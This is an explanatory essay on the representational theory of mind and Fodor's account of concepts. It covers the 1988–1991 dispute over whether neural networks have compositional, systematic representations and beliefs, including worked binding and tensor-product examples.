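# The representational theory of mind as a standard for intelligible explanations of machine behaviour

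## What the representational theory of mind says about concepts

The representational theory of mind, a view in philosophy and cognitive science, holds that anyone who thinks about something has an inner state that stands for that thing, and that a train of thought is a series of such states, each causing the next. Concepts are the smaller representations that make up whole thoughts. For example, a person who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying. The theory is different from what psychologists call "theory of mind", which is the capacity to attribute beliefs and wishes to other people.

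A representation, in the broad sense used here, is any item with semantic properties, meaning that it refers to something or can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines a representational theory as any theory that posits mental items of this kind, whatever it calls them (ideas, images, percepts, thoughts). Such theories go back at least to Aristotle.

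### From mental images to mental words

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research, places the Scholastics, Descartes and Locke in the same tradition. Locke in 1690 and Hume in 1739 called the basic representations "ideas", which early holders of the theory often took to be mental images (Margolis and Laurence, *Concepts*, 2023). Simple ideas combined into complex ones, so the ideas of red and of a cup could form the idea of a red cup.

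Images turned out to be a poor medium for thought. Berkeley objected that they lack generality, since an image of a cup shows a cup of some particular shape, while the concept of a cup has to cover all cups. Wittgenstein stressed that images are ambiguous. A picture of a red cup fits the thought that the cup is upright as well as it fits the thought that the cup is red. Nelson Goodman pointed out that resemblance is symmetric, so the cup resembles its image as much as the image resembles the cup, but the cup does not represent the image. It is also hard to see what picture could show that the cup is *not* red, or that *if* it is red then it belongs to Anna.

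An older tradition had already compared thought to language instead of pictures. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language in his *Summa Logicae* of about 1323. The idea was popular in the late Middle Ages, faded in the sixteenth century and then played little serious role until 1975, when the American philosopher Jerry Fodor published *The Language of Thought*. Fodor argued that the best available psychological theories of perception, decision-making and language comprehension already posited operations on mental symbols, so anyone who accepted the theories had good reason to accept the symbols. His argument rests partly on the lack of alternatives, as he acknowledged. In a later book on Hume, quoted in McGinn's *Fodor's RTM*, he wrote that either thinking consists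 of causal interactions among representations or "we really are entirely in the dark".

### Four claims and a red cup

Fodor set out the basic reasoning in a 1980 paper that Haugeland reprinted in *Mind Design*. To think that Marvin is melancholy is to represent Marvin as melancholy, which requires standing in some relation to a representation with that content. Mental states can therefore differ in their representation, as when someone thinks about Sam instead of Marvin, or in the person's relation to it, as when someone hopes or doubts that Marvin is melancholy instead of thinking it. Fodor found it hard to believe that a serious psychology could manage with fewer distinctions, and he held that anyone who wanted more had to argue for them.

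Four claims make up the theory in the form that Fodor and much of cognitive science came to hold:

- People have inner representations, and these have content.
- The representations combine, and what a combination represents depends on what its parts represent and how they fit together.
- Thinking is a causal process in which representations bring about further representations, and this process responds to their form.
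- Believing something and wanting it are different relations to the same representation.

When a person thinks that the cup is red, one part of the thought stands for an entity, the cup, and another stands for an attribute, being red. These parts are concepts, which philosophers usually write in capitals, as CUP and RED. People also have concepts of named individuals and of abstract things such as numbers, as Shea (2024) notes in *Concepts*.

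Every concept has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical state that represents something, presumably a brain state, and the content is what it represents. A vehicle need not have the properties it represents. The ink of a printed word is a vehicle, for example, and the word "red" can be printed in black ink. If someone thinks about a cup today and again tomorrow, two instances ("tokens") of the same type of representation occur, much as the word "cup" can occur twice on a page. Two different vehicles can also refer to the same thing. Shea gives the example of Babylonian astronomers, who had one concept for the morning star and another for the evening star and did not realise that both were Venus.

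The concepts RED and CUP can combine into the description RED CUP, which picks out red cups but makes no claim, or into the judgement THE CUP IS RED, which is true or false. The thought that John loves Mary differs from the thought that Mary loves John because the same concepts are arranged differently. Philosophers call the general principle compositionality, meaning that the contents of the parts and the way they combine fix the content of the whole.

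Practically everyone agrees that when a person believes that the cup is red and the cup is full, *what* they believe is complex. Fodor's version of the principle is more demanding. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he claimed that the mental state is complex too. Whenever the whole representation occurs, so do all its parts, and each part is of the same type as the one that occurs in other thoughts. So the thought that the cup is red and the thought that the door is red should share a component, RED, which is physically present both times. A mind that registered the redness of the cup in a single state with no such component would still represent a red cup, but not by means of concepts in Fodor's sense. Many theorists make this kind of reuse a condition of having concepts. On the "generality constraint", which Shea credits to Evans (1982), someone who has the concepts ANJI, BRYCE and LOVES can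 think that Anji loves Bryce and also that Bryce loves Anji. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn built an argument on a similar observation in 1988.

On the most defensible reading, combining concepts means combining what they refer to. A person's concept of cups comes with stored information, such as that cups hold drinks, that they break, and what a typical one looks like. Shea calls this store a "conception" and keeps "concept" for the representation itself. The standard example of why the distinction matters is PET FISH. A typical pet is something like a dog, a typical fish is something like a trout, and a typical pet fish is perhaps a goldfish, which nobody could work out from the dog and the trout. Fodor concluded in his 1998 book *Concepts* that concepts cannot be prototypes, that is, summaries of typical features. He also argued that concepts expressed by single words have no internal structure.

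Laurence and Margolis (1999), in *Review of Jerry A. Fodor's Concepts Where Cognitive Science Went Wrong*, rejected the argument against prototypes because a psychologist can hold that a concept has both a core, which settles what it refers to, and a prototype, which helps with quick recognition. Only the cores then need to combine. This seems right. It preserves compositionality for reference, but gives no reason to expect a concept's associated stereotypes and images to combine as neatly. Fodor's 1998 book also requires that concepts be mental particulars, that things fall under them, that people learn quite a lot of them, and that different people can share them (Stainton and Viger, 2000).

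The account so far does not settle whether the person at the table *believes* that the cup is red. Believing, wanting, fearing and intending are propositional attitudes, Bertrand Russell's term for states directed at a proposition. On Fodor's analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy formulates it, a person believes that *p* if and only if there is a mental representation *S* such that the person stands in the belief relation to *S*, and *S* means that *p*. The analysis of desire differs only in the relation. Many philosophers use Stephen Schiffer's (1981) shorthand, in which believing something means having the representation in one's "belief box" and wanting it means having the representation in one's "desire box".

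The boxes stand for causal roles. In the belief box, THE CUP IS RED is a premise for reasoning and a guide to action, so a person asked for the red cup hands this one over. In the desire box, it motivates the person to make the cup red, so if they believe the cup is white, they may look for paint. *Intentionality and the Rise of Cognitive Neuroscience* draws the same contrast with a light that a person either believes is on or wants to be on. Margolis and Laurence think it simpler to say that an active belief just *is* a representation with the belief role, with no further relation between person and representation, though the difference seems to matter little.

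Read strictly, the definition requires a mental representation for every belief, including beliefs a person has never considered. Daniel Dennett objected that most people believed zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild before anyone raised the matter, and it is not plausible that a representation of this had been in the belief box all along. Fodor answered by restricting the theory to states that play a causal role. If the belief about zebras never enters into anyone's reasoning, no representation of it needs to exist, and a person forms one once the question comes up. Fodor treated rules of inference similarly. Someone who infers that the cup is red from the belief that the cup is red and the cup is full conforms to a rule of logic, but need not represent the rule.

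The answer works, but it implies that a complete inventory of a person's explicit representations would leave out much of what the person believes in the everyday sense, and could also leave out the rules by which the person reasons.

### How a process driven by form can respect meaning

The theory depends most on its claim about form, which is also the hardest to make precise. "Form" means whatever a process can respond to in a representation apart from its meaning, as a typesetter can sort letters by shape without reading the text. In the 1980 paper in Haugeland's volume, Fodor conceded that the notion would have to stay intuitive and metaphorical. Still, if thinking responds only to form, two of a person's thoughts can differ in content only if their representations also differ in form. For example, the thought that the cup is red and the thought that the cup is blue must differ in some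 way that a physical process could detect.

Formal logic shows how such a process can still take steps that make sense given what the representations mean. For example, the person might have a representation of the form X AND Y, where X is THE CUP IS RED and Y is THE CUP IS FULL. One rule of inference permits the step from X AND Y to X. To apply it, a process has to detect the symbol AND and detach what comes before it, whatever X and Y are about. The step never leads from a truth to a falsehood, because AND expresses conjunction, and a conjunction is true only when both halves are true. Logicians choose rules that preserve truth in this way, and Alan Turing's work of 1936 showed how a mechanism could apply such rules one step at a time.

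If thinking works like this, the same episode has two correct descriptions. The physical description gives causes, with one structured physical state bringing about another. The description in terms of content gives reasons that another person can follow, such as that the person believed the cup was red because they believed it was red and full. Each step in one description corresponds to a step in the other because the form of the representations corresponds to their meaning. This is why the theory promises explanations that are both causal and intelligible, and why many researchers thought Fodor had shown how a physical system could be rational. In *Concepts at the Interface*, Shea (2024) likewise credits the theory with the promise of explaining what appears to the thinker as a series of meaningful thoughts by a causal sequence of physical representations.

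The worked cases are nearly all logical ones, but Shea argues that step-by-step reasoning is only part of how people think things through. They also call up images, simulate movements and react emotionally to the possibilities they imagine. He still thinks the theory can succeed. In his view, a concept is a component of reasoning and also gives access to these other kinds of information. But then rules that apply to form explain only part of the process, and the theory needs a separate explanation of why the other parts tend to make sense.

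A process that responds only to the form of a representation cannot check whether the representation is true, or even whether it refers to anything. A person who hallucinates a red cup may reason exactly like a person who sees one. Fodor accepted this and called it "methodological solipsism". He also accepted that this kind of psychology would not cover knowing and seeing, which require a fact about the world as well as a state of the thinker.

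A more serious objection is that if the form of a mental state explains its effects, its meaning may have no causal role. Stephen Stich argued in 1983 that a mental state's causal powers depend on its intrinsic structure, whereas its content depends on external factors such as its history and its relations to the environment, so content cannot figure in a causal explanation of behaviour. This conflicts with how people ordinarily explain one another's behaviour. Someone walks to the grocery store because their intention is about the grocery store, and if it had been about the post office, they would have gone somewhere else. If Stich is right, the explanation in terms of reasons is still easy to follow, but it does not describe what caused the walk.

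Fodor spent much of the 1990s on a reply, which philosophers widely regard as problematic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Ned Block, Tyler Burge, Christopher Peacocke and others deny that mental processes respond to form alone. They hold that a symbol's meaning sometimes influences what happens to it, even though no inner reader consults that meaning. Similarly, a baseball's momentum affects whether a window breaks, although the window does not represent momentum. But philosophers who accept this view lose Fodor's explanation of why thinking respects meaning, and few of them have worked on a replacement.

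How serious the objection is depends on what one wants from an explanation. As long as form and content stay aligned, someone who knows the contents can work out what the process will do and what it would have done had the contents been different. That may be enough for most explanations. But these explanations then depend on the alignment, and so on whatever gives a representation its content, which a separate theory has to explain.

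### What a one-line summary leaves out

One could summarise the theory as saying that concepts are associated with entities, attributes and their combinations. This keeps the claim that there are representations with content, but "associated with" is weaker than "stands for". People associate umbrellas with rain, for example, but an umbrella does not represent rain. The summary also keeps the claim that representations combine, but leaves open whether the combination is a description, such as RED CUP, or a judgement, such as THE CUP IS RED.

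Describing a mind only as representing entities, attributes and their combinations leaves out the causal process and the attitudes. A museum catalogue fits that description, with entries for objects, a column for colours and records such as "cup, red", but its records don't cause one another and it has no beliefs or desires. Suppose two people are in front of a white cup, and one mistakenly believes that it is red while the other wants it to be red. A list of the entities, attributes and combinations each person represents could be the same for both, so nobody could tell from it which of them would hand over the cup when asked for a red one and which would go to find paint.

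Adding the attitudes to the list helps but is not enough. A person may want the cup to be red and believe that there is paint in the shed without connecting the two. To explain why the person walks to the shed, we have to say that the desire and the belief jointly caused the walk. Explanations of behaviour therefore depend mostly on the parts of the theory that the summary omits.

### The language of thought is a further hypothesis

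The idea that thoughts are sentences in the head belongs to the language of thought hypothesis, a claim about the structure of mental representations. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, treat it as one of a broader family of theories on which much of cognition consists of formal computations over representations. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* also distinguishes it from two related views: that attitudes are relations to mental representations, and that mental processes are causal processes defined over the syntax of those representations.

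Philosophers who posit a mental language usually mean that it has something like words, including predicates and names, and counterparts of "and", "not", "if" and "all". One can accept inner representations and compositionality without accepting any of this. David Armstrong (1973) proposed that beliefs are relations to mental maps. A map of the kitchen with a red mark where the cup stands has parts, and what the map represents depends on those parts and their arrangement. Such a map could sit in a belief box and help cause someone to reach in the right direction. Someone who thought entirely in maps could satisfy all four claims about the cup.

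Logically complex thoughts are difficult to represent with maps. The negation of a map is not a map, and neither is the disjunction of two maps, yet people have beliefs such as "if the cup is not red, then either Anna has swapped it or the light is bad." This is a good reason to think that *some* human thought has logical structure, but not that all of it does. Many cognitive scientists accept a mixture of formats, and Fodor himself suggested in 1975 that mental images exist alongside mental sentences.

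Writers use the names inconsistently, which causes a fair amount of confusion. In 1987 Fodor used "representational theory of mind" for the combined claim that attitudes are relations to representations and that thought processes are causal sequences of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recommends keeping the name for the more general view that mental representations exist, since one could accept representations in perception and deny that they figure in thought. *Lot 2*, a review of Fodor's 2008 book, includes both syntax and computation in the definition. In the paper that Haugeland reprinted, Fodor had described the claim that thinking responds only to form as distinct from the representational theory and stronger than it. A philosopher can therefore accept some of the four claims about the cup and reject others.

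### Two rival accounts of what a concept is

The representational theory holds that a concept is something in the thinker. In 1999 Laurence and Margolis called this a minority view among philosophers. By 2023 they described it as the default position in cognitive science, with wide support in the philosophy of mind. The view has two main rivals.

On one view, concepts are abilities. To have the concept CUP is to be able to tell cups from other things and to draw certain inferences about them. Defenders of this view, including Michael Dummett and Anthony Kenny, deny that a concept is a mental particular, whether an image or a word. Following Wittgenstein, they doubt that mental representations explain anything. Dummett argues from language learning, where a person can understand a second language by translating it into a first. If the person understands the first language by translating it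 into a mental language, we still have to explain how they understand the mental language. Either each explanation requires a further language, or we may as well stop at the public language and explain its meaning directly.

The claim about form partly answers Dummett's complaint. The process that operates on mental symbols responds to their form and does not interpret them, so nobody has to understand the symbols and there is no regress of interpreters. But the claim does not explain where the symbols get their content, so that part of the complaint remains. The abilities view also has problems. It offers little account of the processes by which one thought leads to another, and its defenders have difficulty explaining how people can think indefinitely many new thoughts. If they stay neutral on whether representations exist, critics can reply that representations best explain the abilities.

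The other rival holds that concepts are abstract objects, usually what Gottlob Frege called senses. A sense is a way of presenting a thing. George Orwell and Eric Blair are the same man, but someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair and not from being told that Orwell is Orwell. Peacocke counts two concepts as distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. Defenders of this view hold that a concept is the meaning of a word or thought and not a psychological entity. Peacocke argues that there may be concepts no human being will ever acquire, which sounds absurd if concepts are representations in people's minds. Defenders of the representational view reply by distinguishing types of representation from their tokens. They say an unacquired concept is a type of which no mind ever has a token.

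The long-standing difficulty with senses is explaining how anyone can grasp them. Senses are abstract objects, which have no causes or effects, and "grasp" is a metaphor for a relation that still needs an account. Fodor added that if people can think of one man in two ways, it is not clear why they could not also think of one sense in two ways, which would bring back the original problem.

Margolis and Laurence point out that the views can be combined, for instance by treating concepts as mental representations and sorting them by the senses they express. They doubt that the dispute is merely verbal, because the sides also disagree about what should do the explaining. For example, a sense cannot cause a person to reach for the red cup. An ability to recognise red cups is relevant, but someone who asks why the person reached for the cup is largely asking how the person exercises that ability.

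## The dispute over neural networks, 1988 to 1991

On Fodor's theory, thoughts have parts, and thinking depends on how the parts fit together. In the 1980s a growing number of psychologists and computer scientists modelled the mind with neural networks, in which it was hard to find such parts. A neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit has a numerical level of activity, which depends on the activity of the units that feed into it and on the strength, or "weight", of their connections to it. A learning procedure adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs for its training examples. Connectionism is the view that the mind works in roughly this way.

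Fodor and Pylyshyn attacked connectionism as a theory of psychology in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They did not dispute that the brain is a network of neurons. They pointed out that both sides believe in inner representations, since connectionists routinely label units or patterns of activity with what they stand for. The two sides disagreed over whether those representations have meaningful parts, and whether mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. Fodor and Pylyshyn called theories that include both claims "Classical".

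They illustrated the difference with two machines that infer A from A&B. One writes symbols on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears there, it writes P. The other has nodes labelled "A&B" and "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. On the tape, the symbol for A is physically part of the symbol for A&B, whereas the two nodes are only connected. This difference is easy to miss because the label "A&B" also has parts, but the label belongs to the diagram, and relabelling the nodes would not change how the machine runs.

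### The argument from systematicity

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity, meaning that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have certain related ones. In their example, a tourist with a phrase book could memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, but no native speaker is in that position. If understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic as well.

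This first premise is weaker than the one in an older argument, which said that people can in principle think infinitely many thoughts. Some connectionists rejected that as an idealisation, pointing out that people can barely parse "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". It is much harder to deny that people who understand "John loves Mary" understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that animals were systematic too, though they acknowledged that this was an empirical bet. They expected that nobody would find a creature that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but could never learn the reverse.

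The second premise is that shared parts explain systematicity. If both thoughts consist of JOHN, MARY and LOVES, and each concept contributes the same content to both, then a person who can form one thought has everything needed to form the other. If each thought were a single state without parts, a person might be able to have one but not the other, just as someone might understand "rabbit" but not "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn saw no other explanation for systematicity.

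Their explanation also assumes that JOHN and MARY belong to the same category, so that either can fill either position. A symbol system whose rules allowed JOHN only in front of LOVES would have structured representations but would not be systematic.

The third premise is that the representations in connectionist networks lack this kind of structure. An obvious objection is that many networks represent a concept by a pattern over many units, and a pattern has parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that the parts must themselves be representations that can recur in other thoughts, and spreading a representation over many units does not guarantee this. Some connectionists proposed instead that each concept consists of small features, so that CUP might include "has a handle". But a set of features is more like a definition, because "has a handle" is not part of CUP in the way that the word "Mary"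 is part of "John loves Mary".

Finally, Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could have structured symbols if it were used to implement a Turing machine. The psychology would then be classical, and the network model would describe only the hardware. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma. If connectionism cannot explain systematicity, it is inadequate as a theory of the mind's architecture, and if it explains systematicity by implementing a language of thought, it is not an alternative to one.

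### The binding problem in numbers

The third premise is easiest to assess with a small example. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, blue, cup and plate, in that order. Its representations are then:

- red = (1, 0, 0, 0)
- blue = (0, 1, 0, 0)
- cup = (0, 0, 1, 0)
- plate = (0, 0, 0, 1)

To represent a red cup and a blue plate, the network activates all four units, which amounts to adding the four vectors and gives (1, 1, 1, 1). To represent a blue cup and a red plate, it activates the same four units and gets the same result. Using different numbers in the vectors would not help, because the order of addition does not change the sum. The network records which attributes and objects are present but not which attribute belongs to which object, which is known as the binding problem.

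Fodor and Pylyshyn's own example has the same form. The features "John as agent", "loves", "Mary as patient", "Bill as agent", "hates" and "Sally as patient" fit the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. They also fit the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. One could add a separate feature for each combination, but the number of features grows very quickly. With 100 people and 10 verbs, there are 100 × 10 × 100 = 100,000 simple thoughts about who does what to whom, and ten billion ordered pairs of such thoughts. And if the features for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" have nothing in common, nothing in the network explains why the ability to think one goes with the ability to think the other.

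Some connectionists did not recognise their own view in this. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990), Chater and Oaksford objected that structure could not be the main point of disagreement, because researchers had made many attempts to put structured representations into networks. The philosopher David Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn had also made a logical mistake. He published the objection in 1990 and expanded it in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993).

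Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with networks in which each concept has its own unit, then claim that their conclusion still holds if each concept is a pattern over many units. Those two cases cover every network. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument works, it therefore shows that no network can have compositional representations, including one that implements a Turing machine. But everyone agrees that a network of that kind can have them, so the argument leads to a false conclusion.

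A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that when a network implements a Turing machine, its units are only hardware, and the representations are the symbols on the simulated tape. That seems a fair reading of what they say about levels of description. But they would still need to show that no other kind of distributed pattern could have the same advantage, and they gave very little argument for this.

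Chalmers traced the problem to the assumption that each concept has its own fixed units. On a tape, the same symbol can occur in different squares, and its position shows what it combines with. Patterns of activity can also show this if the pattern for a concept varies with the concept it is combined with. His clearest example was the tensor product scheme of Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist.

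In Smolensky's scheme, the network multiplies vectors before adding them. Let red = (1, 0) and blue = (0, 1) be codes for colours, and cup = (1, 0) and plate = (0, 1) codes for objects. The outer product of a colour and an object multiplies each number in the first vector by each number in the second and arranges the results in a grid, with a row for each number in the colour code and a column for each number in the object code. A red cup and a blue plate then give

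$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the identity matrix, while a red plate and a blue cup give

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The two scenes now have different representations, and a later process can recover the cup's colour by multiplying the grid by the vector for cup. The result is (1, 0), or red, for the first scene and (0, 1), or blue, for the second. The same method works for John and Mary, with "lover" and "beloved" in place of the objects.

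In this small example, each cell of the grid is in effect a unit for one combination, such as "red cup". This resembles the remedy that Fodor and Pylyshyn ridiculed, except that a single operation produces every combination. A network that has codes for two colours and two objects and can multiply them can represent all four pairings without anyone designing a feature for each. With more complex codes, no single cell stands for a pair.

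The scheme has drawbacks. If the codes overlap, the answers get mixed together. With plate = (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1), asking for the colour of the cup in the first scene gives (1, 0.6), which is red with a lot of blue mixed in. The grids also grow quickly. Two codes of 100 numbers each produce 10,000 cells, and binding the result to a third code of that length produces a million. Finally, a scene with a red cup and a blue cup gets the same grid as a scene with one cup that is both red and blue, unless the network has a separate code for each cup.

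### Whether structure without separate parts is enough

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied to Smolensky in 1990. Fodor's theory requires the parts of a representation to be present whenever the whole is, but the grid for a red cup does not contain the vectors for red and cup as separate items. Fodor and McLaughlin argued that although a process could recover these vectors, they are not present until it does, and so cannot cause anything before then.

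Chalmers tested this with a network design by Jordan Pollack. The network compresses three items of 13 numbers each into one list of 13 numbers and learns to reconstruct the original 39 from it. Since the compressed list is the same length as an item, it can serve as one item in a larger structure, so a whole sentence with its grammatical structure becomes a list of 13 numbers. Chalmers used five words for each of three positions, which gave 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones such as "Michael is loved by John".

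He then trained a second network on 75 of the pairs to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence directly into the 13 numbers for its passive. It produced the right passive for all of the other 50 active sentences, and the reverse transformation worked equally well. The second network never unpacked a sentence into words. This is a counterexample to the claim that a process can respond to structure only if the parts are separately present.

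Chalmers's experiment is weaker evidence about systematicity. The compressing network had trained on all 250 sentences, so the test sentences were new only to the second network. Chalmers also chose the training pairs at random, so every name had almost certainly appeared in every position. A stricter test would train a network on sentences where John only loves others, then check whether it could handle sentences where John is loved. Chalmers said the experiment was not a model of learning, because people can form a passive without first meeting more than half of all possible sentences.

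Fodor and McLaughlin also raised an objection that no single demonstration could meet. They argued that systematicity is a law about minds, so a theory has to explain why minds *must* be systematic. Someone can wire a network so that it represents "John loves Mary" if and only if it represents "Mary loves John", but the same architecture allows wirings that link "John loves Mary" to something unrelated.

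Chalmers answered that a human brain would also fail to be systematic if it were wired differently. He thought the important question was whether normal development reliably leads to the right wiring, and he admitted that connectionists had no account of this. His answer seems right. Classical architectures also permit systems that are not systematic, as the rule about JOHN and LOVES shows, so their defenders also need to explain why people end up with the right rules.

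By 1994, researchers had claimed that quite a few network models met the challenge. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged that it was generally unclear whether they did. This was partly because the two sides had never agreed on what would count as success.

Later tests were stricter. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to translate commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. The networks did well on new commands chosen at random, but when their training included "jump" only on its own, they almost always failed at "jump twice". In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a network on a long series of small artificial languages, each of which required it to combine new words. It then did about as well as people on a test with made-up words, but failed at kinds of generalisation it had not been trained on.

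The first result supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's suspicion that networks do not become systematic automatically. The second suggests that the right training can produce a fair amount of systematicity in a network whose designers built in no symbols. This is the kind of developmental account that Chalmers said was missing. It does not show that connectionism offers an alternative to classical psychology, because the training might have produced something like symbols inside the network. Test scores cannot show whether it did, so researchers have to look at the internal states, as they have since done in searching for binding inside language models.

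### Whether distributed networks have beliefs

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionism is false as a theory of the mind. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) asked what would follow if it were true. They argued that if a certain kind of network turns out to give the best account of human memory, people have no beliefs. They did not say whether such networks would succeed.

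Eliminativism about something is the claim that it does not exist. Scientists concluded that there was no phlogiston when a better theory of combustion did not include it. But when Copernicus showed that Ptolemy was badly wrong about the planets, he did not show that there were no planets. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that nobody has a general rule for telling the two kinds of case apart. Their test was whether the new theory contains anything that one could plausibly identify with what the old one described, and they accepted that this is a matter of judgement.

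Ramsey and colleagues needed to say what ordinary psychology takes beliefs to be. On their account, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain or lose one at a time. Henry can wake up from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Beliefs are also semantically interpretable, since Henry's belief explains where he looks by virtue of being the belief that the keys are in the refrigerator. And they are causally active on some occasions and not others. Ramsey and colleagues called the combination "propositional modularity".

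They illustrated the causal part with an example about Inspector Clouseau. A butler claims to have spent the evening at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. Ordinary psychology assumes that there is a fact about whether he used the belief about the hotel, the one about the train, or both.

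Ramsey and colleagues then built a network for which, they claimed, such questions make no sense. Network A has 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. Each input is a sentence coded as eight digits for the subject and eight for the rest, so "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111. An output near 1 means "true" and one near 0 means "false". They trained the network on ten true sentences, such as "Fish have scales", and six false ones, such as "Cats have gills", until the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one.

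The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16. No part of it stores the information that dogs have fur. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network has 68 weights and 5 biases (constants that affect a unit's activity), and each answer depends on many of these numbers.

Network B differed from Network A only in having been trained on a seventeenth sentence, "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, one could point to the added item. Networks A and B differed in many small ways throughout, and none of these differences corresponded to the new sentence. Ramsey and colleagues added that indefinitely many networks could store the information that dogs have fur without having anything else in common that connectionist theory could describe. "Believes that dogs have fur" would then be useless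 for stating scientific laws. Fodor had suggested this version of the argument to them. It also suits someone who is certain that beliefs exist, who can use it to conclude that such networks are the wrong model of the mind.

The widespread differences between the two networks do not show that adding a single fact requires widespread changes. Training usually starts from random weights, and two networks that start from different random weights will normally end up with different weights throughout, even if they train on the same sentences.

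Ramsey and colleagues considered several objections. One was that the network might store each sentence separately in a way that is hard to see, just as a computer can scatter the pieces of a sentence across its memory and still delete that sentence alone. They conceded that they could not rule this out and that it would seriously undermine their argument if true, but they thought critics had to show that it was likely. Another was that a belief could be the pattern of activity that a sentence produces in the four hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was (21, 75, 73, 12). But the pattern lasts only as long as the input does, whereas people can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials and rarely think about it.

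Critics then proposed that a belief is the network's lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues replied that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so there is no clear sense in which one could have had an effect on a given occasion while another did not. The question about Clouseau would therefore still have no answer.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, rejected the inference that a proposition's representation has no causal role if no separate part of the network represents that proposition, because a representation spread over the whole network can still have effects. She compared beliefs with the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics even though the complicated chemical structure that realises it may be of no special interest to biochemists. She also cited a simple network by Malcolm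 Forster and Eric Saidel in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though it is stored in a distributed way.

Egan also noted that classical theorists treat some long-standing beliefs, such as the belief that zebras do not wear overcoats, as only dispositions. If classical theories can do this, it is unfair to criticise network models for doing the same, at least for beliefs that are not currently active.

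Egan is right that distributed storage does not by itself show that beliefs are unreal. The question about Clouseau is harder to dismiss because it concerns beliefs that are active. But Network A is a poor test of it, because the network judges one sentence at a time and never draws a conclusion from two stored facts. Training another network without "Dogs have legs" could show whether Network A's answer to "Cats have legs" depended on having been trained on that sentence, but not which inner state was active when it answered. For a network that does reason in several steps, the natural test is to remove or change one piece of stored information, keep everything else the same, and see whether the conclusion changes. Since Ramsey and colleagues conceded that hidden separate storage is possible, their conclusion about any particular network depends on the results of such tests.

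### Fodor's claim that primitive concepts cannot be learned

Anyone who applies Fodor's theory to a trained network also takes on his awkward claim about learning, that most concepts, including CARBURETOR, are innate. Rule and Piantadosi (2025) reconstruct how he came to hold this view in *The End of Radical Concept Nativism*.

Fodor thought that learning a concept could only mean forming hypotheses and testing them. In a typical experiment, people see objects of various sizes and colours and have to work out what the experimenter means by "dax". Suppose the answer is "small or red". To test that hypothesis, a person must already be able to think SMALL OR RED. They learn only that the word goes with this concept. If a concept is primitive, meaning that it does not consist of simpler concepts, any hypothesis that expressed its content would already have to contain it. So primitive concepts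 cannot be learned, and neither can anything that would let a mind express more than it could before. Rule and Piantadosi compare this with the programming language Python, where writing a program cannot increase what the language is able to express.

This conclusion would be tolerable if few concepts were primitive. But Fodor thought single-word concepts had no internal structure, so almost all of them would have to be innate. In 2008 he argued that complex concepts cannot be learned either.

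A neural network usually starts with random weights, so it would be strange to say that it already has the concept of a cup. After training, researchers may want to say that it does. On Fodor's view, they would have to say that the network built the concept out of simpler ones it started with, had it from the beginning, or acquired it by some process other than learning, which Fodor compared to a blow on the head. None of these options is attractive to someone who thinks the network learned the concept from its training data.

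The argument applies to networks in one sense. As Rule and Piantadosi explain, a network's design fixes which combinations of weights are possible, and training only selects among them. But this doesn't show that the network had the concept before training, just as a blank sheet of paper limits which drawings will fit on it but doesn't already contain them. The usual training procedure changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, which doesn't require the network to represent a candidate concept and then test it. Fodor could decline to call this learning, but it differs from acquiring a concept through a blow on the head, because what the network acquires depends systematically on the data.

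Rule and Piantadosi's own rebuttal has three parts. First, they think that people probably have no theoretical expressive power left to gain, so it is a mistake to require concept learning to increase it. In practice, memory and time limit people, and learning a useful new combination can greatly extend what they can think within those limits. Second, they argue that most concepts very likely have internal computational structure, perhaps made of parts that are not themselves concepts. Third, they reject the assumption that a person either has a concept or lacks it, and propose a measure from information theory instead. Someone who has just heard that *fierljeppen* is a Dutch sport of vaulting across canals on a pole has some grasp of the concept, though much less than a competitor has.

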